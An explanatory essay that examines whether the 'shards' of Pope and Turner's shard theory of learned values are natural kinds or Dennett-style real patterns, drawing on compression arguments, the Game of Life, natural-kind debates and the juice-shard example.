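# Shards as real patterns rather than natural kinds

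## What shards are and why their boundaries are disputed

Shard theory is an account of how agents that learn from reward, both people and artificial neural networks, come to want things. Quintin Pope, a doctoral student at Oregon State University, and Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, set it out in 2022. They propose that such an agent has a collection of learned influences on its decisions, called shards, rather than a single goal that it pursues everywhere. Each shard is active in some circumstances and inactive in the rest. Someone may have one shard to do with friends and another to do with sweets, and may act quite differently depending on which is active. Pope and Turner hope the account will help people who build AI systems to predict, and perhaps to choose, what those systems end up valuing.

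Nobody has settled how many shards an agent has or where one stops and the next starts, and there is no agreed procedure for finding out. There may be more than one correct way to divide an agent into shards. On that view, the choice depends on what one wants to predict or change, but each division can still be right or wrong as a matter of fact. A critic may instead think that the theory is unfinished and that the boundaries still have to be located.

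### How reward changes a network

An artificial neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each dot in a picture, passes them through layers of simple units, and produces other numbers, such as the probability of turning left. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, the host, Daniel Filan, likened the adjustable quantities to knobs, and Pope took up the comparison, saying that the knobs are the weights in a network and the connections between nerve cells in a brain. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay fixed. The numbers flowing through the units, called activations, differ with every input, so "switching on" happens among the activations.

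In reinforcement learning nobody shows the network the right answer. It acts, and a number, the reward, follows. The simplest training rule of this sort, known as REINFORCE, fits on one line:

θ ← θ + α · R · ∇θ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for all the weights, s for the input, a for the action the network took, π(a | s) for the probability it gave that action, R for the reward and α for a small step size. The last factor is a gradient, a list with one entry per weight. Each entry measures how much a slight increase in that weight would raise the (log) probability of the action. The update therefore changes a weight more the more it influenced the action, and leaves it unchanged if it had no influence.

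Credit assignment is the task of deciding which of the many things an agent did or computed led to the reward. In this rule, the gradient assigns credit by degrees. One reward usually shifts many weights, most of them very slightly, and the rule does not separate the weights that belong to the rewarded behaviour from the rest.

Pope and Turner assume that the brain does something similar, but they do not commit to a particular algorithm. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary of their essay, gives an everyday example. A friend's smile activates a person's reward circuitry. Credit assignment then strengthens the thoughts that came just before, such as the decision to spend time with the friend or to tell a joke, which has a lasting influence on later decisions. A reinforcement event is a moment like this, when reward makes the computations credited with it more likely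 to run again.

An agent's built-in rewards are a poor guide to how many shards it has, because each kind of reward doesn't produce exactly one shard. Pope described reward on AXRP as the chisel that shapes an agent's values. The resulting values need not resemble the reward. For example, the reward circuitry may respond to a smile, but the thoughts it strengthens are about a friend. Agents can also learn to find new things rewarding. Pope noted that if a trainer makes a sound before each treat, the dog eventually finds the sound rewarding too.

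### The definition, and what it leaves open

Pope and Turner define a shard of value as the "contextually activated computations which are downstream of similar historical reinforcement events". In other words, a shard is a set of computations in a trained agent that activate in certain contexts, influence the agent's decisions, and result from similar past rewards.

"Context" here means only the inputs that reach a given circuit, which is a connected group of units or nerve cells. The situation outside the agent matters only so far as it affects those inputs. Two people at the same dinner table can be in different contexts because one of them is thinking about an absent friend. The context can also be wholly internal. Pope gives the example of a shard that activates when a person is thinking rudely and pushes the next thought towards politeness.

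Shards help to explain why people hide Oreos from themselves. Hiding them would achieve nothing for someone with a fixed preference between eating biscuits and staying fit. On Pope's account, the shards active during calm reflection steer the person away from seeing the Oreos, because seeing them would activate a shard that favours eating them.

The Oreo-hider might have two shards, one for biscuits and one for fitness, or three, if health and looking good count separately. The count depends mostly on what "similar" means. Suppose someone scored the similarity of every two reinforcement events in a person's past from 0 to 1, and assigned two events to the same shard whenever their score passed some threshold. A threshold close to 1 would give nearly every event its own shard, while a threshold of 0 would put everything the person had ever learned from reward into a single shard. Pope and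 Turner specify neither a threshold nor a way of scoring. They call a part of a shard that itself activates only in certain contexts a subshard, but it is just as unclear whether a given item is a small shard or a large subshard.

Shards also lack clear boundaries. Pope and Turner deny that they are small agents, each with its own model of the world, and guess that most shards pursue goals only as a bacterium or a thermostat does. Because the friend shard and the biscuit shard use the same world model, we can't separate them by finding where one model ends and another begins. It is also hard to say whether the circuits that recognise a friend's face belong to one shard, several, or none.

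Filan came close to asking about this directly. Pope had distinguished two jobs in decision-making, coming up with plans and choosing between them, and Filan asked whether a single shard could do both. Pope replied that one could say that some shards specialise in one job, that there are different versions of the same underlying shard, or that the shards divide cleanly between the two jobs. He saw no basis for preferring any of these descriptions and thought that having an opinion would go beyond his evidence. He may have meant that the descriptions are equally good, or only that nobody yet knows which is true.

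Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, made this criticism explicitly in a December 2022 appraisal. As far as he could tell, the theory had no "super precise definition" of a shard and no procedure for identifying an agent's shards from a description of the agent, though he added that people were working on this. He was unsure how he would find a shard in a neural network "or even myself", and he urged the theorists to produce a formal version of the theory, even a toy one. Turner has since agreed that the theory needs more precision. Chan also worded its first thesis cautiously, writing that agents are "well modeled as" being made of shards. A model can be useful without being literally true, as when engineers model traffic as a fluid.

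An early reader of the 2022 essay asked exactly how many neurons are in a shard, whether that number changes over time, and whether training ever moves a neuron from one shard to another. These questions are reasonable, but they assume that neurons could in principle be sorted into shards. Shards are defined in terms of computations, and the same neuron can take part in many computations.

Turner once joked that shard theory had been confirmed because he noticed, while downloading gpt-neox-20b, a language model with some 20 billion weights, that it had exactly 46 shards. He had another model, GPT-4, name a few of them, including a "Procrastination Shard". These shards were storage files, into which engineers split a large model's weights for convenience. Their boundaries are determinate, meaning that for every weight there is a fact about whether it falls inside a given file. Each weight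 sits in one file, and everyone who counts the files gets the same total. But the boundaries explain nothing about what the model does, and saving the model again in bigger files would reduce the number of shards. A boundary can therefore be determinate without corresponding to anything of interest.

### Three views of what a shard is

One view is that shards are natural kinds, groupings that reflect the structure of the world and not only the purposes of those who classify, as many philosophers take gold to be. Training would then leave an agent with a definite set of shards, and the missing count would be a fact that nobody has found yet. No one seems to have argued for this explicitly about shards; it is more an expectation behind requests for neuron counts. (Chan need not share it, since a working definition could be useful without picking out a natural kind.) The general view does have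 defenders. *specialization is a driver of natural ontology* assumes that a substantial part of what makes something a good object does not depend on the observer. A squirrel's cells share a genome, which often coincides with the squirrel's boundary, but the essay proposes that people usually care about whether the parts act roughly as one agent with one goal, rather than about the shared genome. Shards may fit that standard poorly, because Pope and Turner expect the subshards of one shard generally to steer towards different futures. The standard also yields objects inside objects. The essay accepts that when an organisation acts in concert, its boundary matters more than the boundaries of its members.

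On the second view, shards are real patterns, a term the philosopher Daniel Dennett used in 1991 for regularities that allow a shorter description of some data than listing the data one by one. The same data can contain several such regularities, so there can be several correct carvings, or ways of dividing an agent's learned computations into shards. In a common picture of shards in a network, each active computation adds something to the score of each possible action, and the totals determine how probable each action is. If three computations contribute a, b and c, the total is the same whether the first two are grouped into one shard, (a + b) + c, or the last two are, a + (b + c). The sum alone is no reason to prefer either carving, but other facts can be, for instance that the first two computations switch on in the same contexts and the third does not.

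The pattern view doesn't make every definable grouping worth taking seriously. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett compares centres of gravity with his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost. Both are abstract points with the same metaphysical status, but centres of gravity deserve to be taken seriously because they are good abstract objects, and he is content to call them real for that reason. A shard defined as all the computations that reward happened to strengthen on Tuesdays would deserve no more attention than the lost sock centre.

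The third view is that "shard" is only a manner of speaking. Another early reader wondered whether sharding was a claim about what kind of network an agent contains or just a way to describe what networks do in terms that people understand. If it is the latter, talk of shards may be handy, but it adds nothing to the claim that networks learn context-dependent habits. One commentator thought that Pope and Turner could have written "value" for "shard" throughout their essay and lost very little. *ML Interpretation Shard Theory* (2022) raises related questions. Even if an agent repeats what earned reward in the past, why should its behaviour splinter into specific shards, and what would it mean for them to compete inside a network? Someone who can't answer these questions has no reason yet to go beyond the third view. Chan's "well modeled as" is compatible with both the second and third views.

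### Relative to a question, not to an opinion

The second view differs from the third because the number of shards can depend on what one wants to know without being up to us. Maps show how this is possible. A pond 300 metres across takes up 12 millimetres on a walking map at a scale of 1:25,000. On a road map at 1:1,000,000 it would take up 0.3 millimetres, so the mapmaker leaves it out. The two maps therefore support different counts of the county's bodies of water, and neither is mistaken, since a walker and a lorry driver need different things. But once the scale and the smallest size worth drawing are fixed, the count is no longer a matter of choice, and a mapmaker who believes there are nine lakes where there are seven is wrong even if everyone agrees.

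The count of lakes is interest-relative because it depends on which question one asks and which errors one will tolerate. It is still not subjective, because it doesn't depend on what anyone believes the answer to be. A defender of real patterns has to say the same about shards. A single friendship shard may be enough to predict whether a person will accept an invitation. But someone who wants to stop the jokes without ending the friendship has to divide that shard further, which implies that one could weaken the joke-telling computations and leave the rest of the friendship alone. If the friendship fades with the jokes, the division was wrong for its purpose, even if the person who proposed it believed it was right.

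Nobody appears to have defended this view of shards at length, so it has to be pieced together from philosophy of mind and passing remarks. The clearest remark comes from one of the theory's developers, who observed that people usually see a three-layer network trained with REINFORCE as one agent with three layers, but could just as easily draw the boundaries differently. The developer thought that a learning system contains a continuous range of possible subcomponents rather than a finite list of modules. That comes close to saying that there are many ways to divide a system. But the real-pattern view also needs a test that some divisions fail, which the developer's remark does not supply. Without such a test, it would be no different from the third view. Philosophers have not settled whether Dennett's idea supplies one even in general. McAllister (2026) raises this question in the title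 of *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, a chapter in a recent volume on Dennett's essay.

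## Dennett's bar codes and gliders as real patterns

Dennett wrote "Real Patterns" to address whether beliefs are real. He complained that most philosophers thought beliefs must be either as real as viruses or as imaginary as banshees. Jerry Fodor took the first side. People explain one another by beliefs and desires, and on Fodor's view the regularities they notice are real only if they also appear, more sharply, as structures in the brain. Paul Churchland took the other side and expected neuroscience to find patterns so much better that scientists would stop talking about beliefs. Someone who asks how many neurons are in a shard is looking for roughly what Fodor wanted.

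Dennett placed himself between the two. He thought beliefs are real because talk of beliefs captures a pattern in what people do, even if no piece of brain tissue corresponds to any one belief. To defend this, he needed an account of what makes any pattern real, and he first tried it on things simpler than people.

### Three stances

A stance is a strategy for predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, we work out the behaviour of the parts from the laws of nature. From the design stance, we assume that a thing will do what its makers built it to do. In *The Classical Stance*, Mulder (2024) gives the example of a washing machine, where the cotton programme and the water temperature are more helpful for explaining how it gets cotton clean than the chemistry of soap and fat. From the intentional stance, we treat the system as a rational agent, work out what it probably believes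 and wants, and predict that it will act accordingly.

The intentional stance is often the only practical one. Anyone can predict that a person will duck when a brick comes flying at them. To get the same prediction from physics, one would have to trace the light from the brick to the eye and the signals from the optic nerve to the muscles, which Dennett thinks will never be feasible because it requires too much calculation. He grants that where the two strategies conflict, the prediction from physics should be preferred.

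The intentional stance works only if there is some order in people's behaviour, and it is hard to say when such an order is real and when it is only apparent.

### Six noisy frames

Dennett printed six frames, labelled A to F, each with ten rows of ninety dots. The same program made all six by printing ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on along each row. This gives five black squares with white gaps between them, a pattern he called bar code. The program also added noise in different amounts. Frame D is almost perfect. Frames A and C have 25% noise, but the squares are still easy to see. In frame F the noise has erased the squares, so readers have to take Dennett's word that the program was printing bars.

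Dennett doubted that the bar code is still there in frame F. He thought a pattern is something an observer could in principle recognise, so an undetectable pattern is nearly a contradiction in terms. To make "in principle" precise, he considered how many bits it takes to send a frame to someone else, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The crudest method is a bit map, which gives the colour of each dot in turn and takes 900 bits whatever the picture. Frame D can be sent in a shorter message that states the rule for the bars and then lists the few dots that break it.

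By Dennett's test, a pattern is real if the data have a description shorter than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". The description must recover the data exactly, so its length includes both the rule and the corrections.

Most frames can't be given a name as short as the letter F, which takes far fewer than 900 bits to send. The receiver has to be able to decode any of the 2^900 possible frames, so most names would have to be about as long as the bit map. The same reasoning shows that patterns are rare. There are fewer than 2^890 messages shorter than 890 bits, so in any given code fewer than one frame in a thousand has a description that saves more than ten bits.

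### What the corrections cost

Dennett gave no lengths for the shorter messages, but they are easy to estimate. Suppose that 1% noise means that each dot independently has a 1% chance of being the wrong colour. The most efficient code spends few bits on likely events and many on unlikely ones: an event with probability q costs log₂(1/q) bits. A correct dot has a probability of 0.99 and costs about 0.0145 bits, while a wrong dot costs about 6.64. (Fractions of a bit make sense because the code deals with many dots together.) If p is the noise level, the average cost per dot is

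H(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p))

For p = 0.01 this comes to about 0.081 bits per dot, or 73 bits for the frame.

| Noise | Wrong dots, on average | Bits for corrections | Bits left to state the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 73 | 827 |
| 10% | 90 | 422 | 478 |
| 25% | 225 | 730 | 170 |
| 50% | 450 | 900 | 0 |

At 25% noise, the level of frames A and C, bar code passes the test if stating its rule takes fewer than 170 bits. At 50%, a dot is as likely to break the rule as to follow it, so including the rule would only make the message slightly longer than the bit map.

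These figures assume an efficient code. Listing the wrong dots by number takes about ten bits per dot, because counting to 900 takes ten binary digits. At 1% noise, the list takes 90 bits instead of 73, which makes little difference. At 10%, it takes 900 bits and saves nothing, although anyone can still see the bars. The test concerns the best possible description, so a failed attempt to compress data doesn't prove that the data contain no pattern.

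People often don't need an exact copy. Someone might want to know which dots in frame A are wrong, might want to know only that about a quarter of them are, or might not care about the noise at all. Frames A and C count as different pictures only for the first of these purposes.

Fodor could accept all this and add that the bars in frame A are real because the program started with a perfect set of bars and added noise. Dennett made another set of frames to show that a hidden clean pattern isn't necessary. This time he scattered black dots around five centres, densely in the middle and more thinly further out, so that the dark patches had no definite edges. He then sharpened the picture by repeatedly picking three dots in a vertical line and giving all three the majority colour. The result looked much like bar code, with fairly crisp edges that were not in the original scatter. A careful viewer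 can tell the two kinds of picture apart, because the edges in the second kind are more often a dot or so out of place. Dennett argues that it can still be rational to ignore the difference and describe both as bar code. Similarly, training adjusts weights by degrees and never separates them into distinct groups, but a description of shards with sharp boundaries might still be a good one.

### Gliders

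Dennett's next example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It runs on a grid of square cells, each either on or off. At every tick, a cell's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If exactly two are, the cell stays as it is. If exactly three are, it will be on. In every other case it will be off. Anyone who applies this one rule carefully can predict the future of the grid perfectly.

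Some arrangements of cells persist. A glider is a group of five "on" cells that reappears after four ticks, one cell further along a diagonal. Strictly speaking, nothing has moved, since cells only switch on and off in place. But people who know the game talk about gliders travelling across the grid, and about eaters, which can destroy a glider in four ticks and then regain their own shape.

Describing the grid in terms of gliders saves a great deal of work. On a grid of 100 by 100 cells, it takes a million applications of the rule to find out where a lone glider will be after 100 ticks. Someone who knows about gliders can divide 100 by four and move the glider 25 cells along the diagonal. This shortcut doesn't allow for stray "on" cells, which may get in the way and break up the glider.

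The bar code pattern lets us describe an image in fewer bits, whereas gliders mainly save calculation. The starting grid and the rule already determine every later grid, so the history of the game has a short description that doesn't mention gliders. Dennett cared about both kinds of saving, but his test counts only bits.

In principle, one could build a working computer out of gliders, eaters and other such parts, and it could play chess against itself. The science writer William Poundstone calculated that a self-reproducing machine of this sort would need about 10 trillion cells, which would fill a screen three kilometres across at one millimetre per cell. An observer who guessed that the machine was playing chess could often predict what the cells would do next by working out White's best move. The same grid can therefore be cells, gliders or a chess player, depending on the stance, and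 each stance can yield successful predictions.

### Two observers who both get rich

The argument that matters most for shards is about two imaginary gamblers, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next item in a series of data. Jones uses a simple pattern and tolerates many errors. Brown uses a more complicated pattern that finds some order in what Jones regards as noise, and he expects to be wrong only 5% of the time. Each accepts odds that suit his own error rate, and if both patterns are real, both make money. Brown thinks his pattern is more real than Jones's. Jones replies that he is getting just as rich with much less effort, and that if his pattern were an illusion he would be broke.

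Counting bits settles part of this dispute. If Jones is wrong about 25% of the dots, he needs 730 bits to correct a 900-dot frame, while Brown, who is wrong about 5%, needs about 258. Brown's exact description is therefore shorter as long as his rule is less than 472 bits longer than Jones's. But Jones wants to make quick, profitable bets rather than reproduce the frame, and his pattern may be better for that purpose.

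In this example Brown has merely added to Jones's pattern. Dennett then considers a harder case, in which the two conflict. Jones and Brown each attribute a set of beliefs and desires to a woman called Ella. Their accounts largely agree and both predict her well, but Brown expects her to kill herself and Jones does not. If she does, Brown wins that bet, but Jones may have won others, such as whether she would order the steak or the lobster. Suppose that both go on winning some of these disputes, and that no pattern in the wins would let either improve his account. Dennett concludes that there could then be "two different, but equally real, patterns", with no deeper fact to make one of them the true account of Ella's beliefs.

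The philosopher Donald Davidson had compared rival interpretations of a person to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. Dennett thought this understated the conflict between interpretations, because the two scales are just different ways of stating the same temperature, whereas Jones and Brown disagree about whether Ella will live.

A close enough look at her nervous system in the last moments before she acts would favour Brown. Dennett accepts this, but points out that anyone who looks that closely has stopped predicting from beliefs and switched to a more detailed stance. Both interpreters knew that their accounts would sometimes fail and that the details would give some warning when they did. This reply seems right, but it does not show that ties between interpretations actually occur. Dennett admits that one interpretation may often win in the end, for example by coping better with new cases,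 and claims only that this need not always happen. Anyone who holds that an agent can be divided up in several equally good ways would have to show that these stay equally good as the evidence grows.

Jones and Brown can choose what to bet on, how many errors to tolerate and how much calculation to do. Evolution determines similar choices for animals. Dennett borrows an example from the philosopher William Wimsatt, in which an insect-eating bird tracks insects one by one, while an anteater deals with a whole ant-covered area at once and doesn't need to know how many ants there are.

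Nobody can choose whether a bet on a pattern wins. Astrologers see elaborate patterns in events, but, as Dennett remarks, nobody has got rich by betting on those patterns, only by selling them to others. An interpretation of a person can also be plainly wrong. Suppose someone insists that Ella did not want to die, and that she mistook the bullets for chocolates because of some fantasy, which then needs its own explanation. Having to keep adding such excuses is a good reason to give up that interpretation.

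### The choice of language

The length of a description depends on the language it is written in. The rule for bar code might take ten bits in a language that has a single command for it, but 300 in a language designed for drawing curves. In the second language, bar code would fail at 25% noise, where only 170 bits are available. It would be strange if whether the bars are real depended on the choice of notation.

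The choice of language can matter only so much. In any general-purpose programming language, one can write a translator for any other, so switching languages adds at most the translator's length to the shortest description. That length is the same however much data there is. At 25% noise, bar code saves about 0.19 bits per dot, which is 170 bits for 900 dots and about 17,000 for 90,000. With enough data, the saving will exceed the length of any translator, so a large enough pattern passes the test in every such language.

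This helps little if the pattern is small. When a proposed shard accounts for only a few hundred decisions, whether it passes may depend on the language. It is sensible to choose the language before seeing the data, because someone who chose it afterwards could build the frame itself into the language, which is the same trick as the one with short names. It is also sensible to be suspicious of patterns that save only a few bits.

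### Every pattern, plus noise

McAllister's more basic objection starts from the claim that every data set contains every pattern, with some amount of noise. If we subtract any pattern from a data set of the same length, we can call whatever is left over noise. Since the data as a whole have causes, McAllister argues, each component must have causes too, and there is no basis for calling some patterns real and others not. What one scientist regards as noise may also be evidence for another. Astronomers who studied starlight used to disregard the marks that ozone in the Earth's atmosphere left in their measurements, but R. Elizabeth Griffin later used those measurements to find out how ozone levels had changed during the twentieth century.

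Very few patterns save any bits, though one can always do the subtraction. Suppose someone describes frame D as alternating black and white columns, each one dot wide. These thin columns match only about half of the dots, so correcting the mismatches as noise takes about 900 bits. Bar code needs only about 73 bits of corrections if frame D has 1% noise. A second rule could specify where the thin columns are wrong, but the two rules together would be longer than bar code alone. Later writers rule out such patterns with a condition called indispensability, which requires a pattern to capture something that no other available pattern captures in as few bits.

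McAllister also argues against relying on compression. Suppose something in the world causes pattern P, while nothing causes pattern Q. An experimenter could rearrange the other influences on the data so that the noise around P made Q better than P at compressing the data. The compression test would then favour Q, even though P still has a cause and Q still has none. McAllister concludes that whether a pattern has a cause can't depend on what else is mixed in with it.

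Frame F comes close to being an example, because a program that prints bars produced it, but the bars don't help describe it. Dennett is prepared to say the pattern is no longer there, because he is interested in regularities that someone could use. McAllister wants to know which patterns are evidence of structures in the world, and is right that a compression test can't decide that alone. The same limit applies to shards. Reward might have strengthened a computation that leaves no usable trace in the recorded behaviour. A regularity in behaviour might also have several unrelated causes. To find out, one would need other data, such as the network's activations or the effects of changing its weights.

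McAllister further objects that any cut-off for noise is a mere convention. A stipulated limit of 10% noise would be, but Dennett's test puts the cut-off at the break-even point, where describing the data as bar code saves only as many bits as it takes to state the bar code rule. Once the description language is fixed, nobody chooses where that point falls.

Some of McAllister's own examples fit Dennett's view well. Measurements of sea level around the world contain several patterns. The sea surface is about 20 kilometres further from the Earth's centre at the equator than at the poles, because the planet rotates. It is about 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka, because gravity is uneven. It is also about 0.2 metres higher at the Pacific end of the Panama Canal than at the Atlantic end, because of tides, currents and other local influences. Oceanographers use all of these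 patterns, and none is the only correct description of the sea.

### How much reading in is allowed

One could treat the jostling of atoms in a rock as a game of chess by using a long enough code book to pair each state of the rock with a position on the board. In *Really Real Patterns* (2021), the philosopher Tyler Millhouse proposed a stricter test to deal with interpretations like this. The test uses the shortest program that converts the states of a physical system into the states specified by the pattern. The longer that program is, the less real the pattern.

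The program can be short for a chess-playing computer, because the same part of memory stands for the same square throughout the game, but for the rock it has to contain the whole code book, which grows with every move. The Santa Fe Institute, where Millhouse was then a researcher, illustrated his concern with a well-known stunt in brain imaging. To warn their colleagues, scientists scanned a dead salmon and found a signal that correlated with taking another person's perspective. Neuroscientists have to turn measurements into a map of brain activity before they can find a pattern in a brain scan, and this step can create patterns that were never in the brain.

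Millhouse's test makes reality a matter of degree and counts the work of interpretation, which Dennett's test leaves out when it starts from data already in order. But Millhouse's test doesn't replace Dennett's, because a very short program can pick out all the even-numbered units in a network even if that grouping predicts nothing. Both tests also depend on the choice of programming language.

### Who decides what is useful

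Physicists describe a box of water both as a swarm of atoms and as a continuous fluid. Wallace (2024), in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, uses Dennett's idea to explain how both can exist. According to what he calls "Dennett's Criterion", a large-scale object is a pattern, and whether it is real depends on the usefulness of the theories that include it, especially for explanation and prediction. In earlier work he used the same principle to argue that quantum mechanics describes many real worlds.

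Mulder thinks that this argument depends heavily on the word "useful". Physicists can write the quantum state of the universe in many mathematically equivalent ways. Some make it look like a set of separate worlds that behave much as everyday physics would lead one to expect, with a cat awake in one world and asleep in another. Others make it a sum of parts in which the cat is neither simply awake nor simply asleep. A physical process called decoherence keeps the separate worlds from noticeably affecting each other, which makes the first way of writing the state special, but not necessarily more real than the alternatives. On Mulder's reading, all the patterns in the quantum state are real in a weak sense, and those that are useful at large scales are also real in a stronger one. If that is the difference between a real object and a bogus one, what exists seems to depend partly on human needs.

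Wallace's chapter suggests a reply to Mulder, though it was not written as one. A few centimetres of fluid contain about 10^24 atoms, and a full description requires six numbers for each, three for position and three for velocity. But under suitable conditions, a few smoothly varying quantities such as density and temperature follow equations of their own, which physicists have derived from the behaviour of the atoms. Wallace comments that there is "nothing pragmatic about this claim", since it is a piece of mathematics. Convenience matters later, when people describe the fluid in ordinary language. They can treat density as basic and work out the mass of each region from it, or treat mass as basic and work out density. The equations are the same either way, and he thinks physicists care about which description is clearer, not which is true.

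This is a fair answer where a derivation exists. For shards, a comparable result would be a proof that a few quantities, such as how strongly each shard is active, follow rules of their own and predict the agent's choices without the remaining activations. Wallace is cautious about extending his view beyond physics to fields whose theories are less mathematical. He also concedes that the idea of real patterns doesn't by itself explain what the word "real" adds to "useful". His solution is to treat a theory's mathematical structure as primary and its list of objects as secondary. Readers who don't accept that will probably still share Mulder's worry.

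MIT Press published Wallace's and McAllister's chapters in the same volume in 2026. Millhouse, one of the editors, explains in the University of Arizona interview *Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (2026) that Dennett had planned to write a short response to each chapter but died before he could.

### Testing a proposed shard

Suppose someone proposes that a person has a biscuit shard, which switches on whenever biscuits are in sight and leads the person to eat one. In a record of 1,000 occasions, the person ate a biscuit on half of them. A bare list of the choices takes 1,000 bits. If the shard predicts 90% of the choices correctly, the corrections take 469 bits, so the proposal passes Dennett's test if stating it takes fewer than 531 bits.

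Splitting the shard into daytime and evening subshards might reduce the errors to 5%. The corrections would then take 286 bits, so the split is worthwhile if it adds fewer than 183 bits to the rule. Someone who only wants a rough forecast could still reasonably prefer the undivided shard, as Jones preferred his simple pattern.

A bare list can be too easy to beat. If the person had eaten a biscuit on 900 of the 1,000 occasions, the rule "always eats one" would also be right 90% of the time, and a shard that did no better would add nothing. Anyone who proposes a shard should therefore compare it with the simplest habit that fits the record. They should also decide beforehand which situations it covers and how many errors they will tolerate, then test whether it predicts choices outside the original record. In a neural network, they would need a short procedure for telling from the activations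 when the shard is on. If the procedure needed a long list of special cases, the shard would do badly on Millhouse's test.

Even very successful predictions of behaviour would not be enough to show that a shard exists, because a shard is defined by computations and past rewards, and quite different computations could lead to the same choices. The evidence therefore has to include the training history and the effects of interfering with the computations. Dennett thought that anyone who finds a predictive pattern has also found something with causal power, which they can check by changing one thing at a time. A "Free Lunch" sign will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and changing its meaning will affect the crowd more than changing its colour. If the biscuit shard is real, weakening the computations that supposedly make it up should change how often the person eats biscuits that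 are in sight, and should have much less effect on choices the shard was not meant to explain.

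## Gold, species and the juice shard as candidate natural kinds

Passing such tests would show that a biscuit shard helps with prediction and control. Realists hope to show that shards are also natural kinds, which would make a list of an agent's shards a discovery, as the list of chemical elements was. The unanswered request for neuron counts is a weaker objection to realism than it seems, because many philosophers accept that a natural kind can have blurred edges.

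### Gold

Gold is the usual example of a natural kind with sharp boundaries. Every gold atom has 79 protons. An atom with 78 is platinum and an atom with 80 is mercury, and since protons come in whole numbers, nothing lies in between. The kind also supports many inductions, which are inferences from observed cases to unobserved ones. A chemist who finds that one lump of pure gold melts at 1,064 °C, conducts electricity and doesn't rust can expect the same of every other lump.

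These inductions hold only under the right conditions. A single atom has no colour or melting point, and tiny particles of gold suspended in water look red. Onishi and Serpico (2021), in *Homeostatic Property Cluster Theory without Homeostatic Mechanisms*, draw on the philosopher Muhammad Ali Khalidi's point that gold's familiar properties appear only when very many atoms come together in suitable surroundings. So a shard could still be a natural kind even though it acts differently in different contexts.

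Chemists could have divided the elements differently and still drawn equally sharp boundaries. In *Natural Kinds as Categorical Bottlenecks* (2015), Franklin-Hall reports Robin Hendry's suggestion that early chemists might have classified elements by atomic weight as well as atomic number if they had cared more about the speed of reactions. Some hydrogen atoms, known as deuterium, have a neutron as well as a proton. They weigh about twice as much as ordinary hydrogen atoms, and reactions that break their bonds can be several times slower. Chemists who cared more about reaction speed might therefore have counted ordinary hydrogen and deuterium as two elements.

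A realist can accept both classifications, since realism allows more than one. But then even chemistry, the realist's best case, has no single count of kinds that holds for every purpose.

### Kinds with blurred edges

Species are a better model for shards than gold is. Wolves and coyotes sometimes interbreed. When one species gradually becomes two, there is no generation in which mothers belong to one species and their young to another. Yet a vet who has studied some tigers knows a great deal about the rest, and many philosophers count species as natural kinds for this reason.

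Others think that a species is one large, scattered individual and that each tiger is a part of it. One could likewise regard the juice shard either as a group of computations or as a single thing made of them. Franklin-Hall points out that this choice makes little difference to the dispute about realism, since one can also ask whether the boundaries of individuals depend on us.

The philosopher Richard Boyd argued that many natural kinds are homeostatic property clusters, sets of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. Such a kind doesn't need a strict definition. Tigers typically have stripes, sharp claws and a taste for meat, but a tiger without stripes is still a tiger. Interbreeding, shared genes and similar development keep the cluster together. Where those processes weaken, the boundaries of the species blur, as Boyd would expect.

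According to Onishi and Serpico, Boyd was responding to a challenge he found in Ian Hacking's work. If a family of things has fuzzy edges, perhaps people rather than nature grouped its members together. Boyd replied that the mechanism groups them. A realist who follows him can therefore accept fuzzy edges, but has to name the mechanism.

Knowing that there is a mechanism also supports predictions that a list of properties can't. In 2013 the biologists Burrows and Sutton described tiny gears that synchronize a young planthopper's hind legs when the insect jumps. Onishi and Serpico argue that anyone who finds such gears on one young planthopper can reasonably expect them on others, because a structure this complex must have some cause that the others probably share. A list of the properties planthoppers were already known to share wouldn't support that prediction, because it didn't include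 gears.

*Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters* (de Canson, 2026) applies Boyd's account to illness. A disease's symptoms, likely course and response to treatment tend to go together because one bodily process underlies them, and de Canson argues that this process is the kind of mechanism Boyd described. For shards, the obvious candidate for such a mechanism is the process by which reward strengthens computations.

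### How a baby acquires a juice shard

Pope and Turner's main example is a baby who learns to like juice. At first the baby has only reflexes, such as grasping, and reward circuitry that responds to sugar. When some juice eventually gets into its mouth, the sugar triggers a reward, and credit assignment strengthens the computations that ran just before, including those that closed the baby's hand on the pouch. After enough repetitions, the baby grabs a juice pouch whenever it sees one in front of it. This behavior is little more than a learned reflex and doesn't help when the pouch is behind the baby.

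Meanwhile, the baby's brain is learning to predict what the baby will see, hear and feel next, and this learning doesn't depend on a sugar reward. It produces a world model in which a pouch still exists when it is out of sight. If the baby now turns round and finds the juice, the reward strengthens the computations that led from "pouch behind me" to turning round.

Later still, the child can plan by predicting where several possible actions would lead and choosing one. Pope and Turner describe the juice shard as bidding for plans that lead to juice, a metaphor for making the child more likely to carry them out. Chan adds that the shard may bring memories of juice to mind in situations where remembering it has helped before.

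A grabbing reflex, a habit of turning round and an influence on plans belong to one shard because the sugar in juice reinforced all of them, even though they have little in common as computations. Biologists group organisms on a similar basis. In some species of anglerfish, a tiny male attaches itself to a female many times its size, and the two count as one species because they share a line of descent, although they look nothing alike. By the same reasoning, the world model isn't part of the juice shard, even though the shard relies on it, because the baby would have learned most of it without any juice.

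*Shard theory is it true for humans*, an essay that compares the theory with psychology and neuroscience, finds that the early part of this story fits what psychologists know about conditioning. A sweet taste sends signals to the ventral tegmental area, a region deep in the brain that releases dopamine in areas involved in emotion, motivation and planning. But the learning is spread across the brain, so an anatomist couldn't find the shard's boundary by looking for the boundary of a region. The essay also objects that the theory leaves out conscious, top-down influences. Someone who reaches for juice may remember that it belongs to a colleague and leave it alone. People learn many such considerations from what others tell them.

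Pope and Turner's definition excludes the thought about the colleague from the juice shard because rewards from juice didn't produce it, even though the thought is about juice and affects whether the person drinks it. In this case, going by history gives a clearer answer than going by subject matter, which helps the realist.

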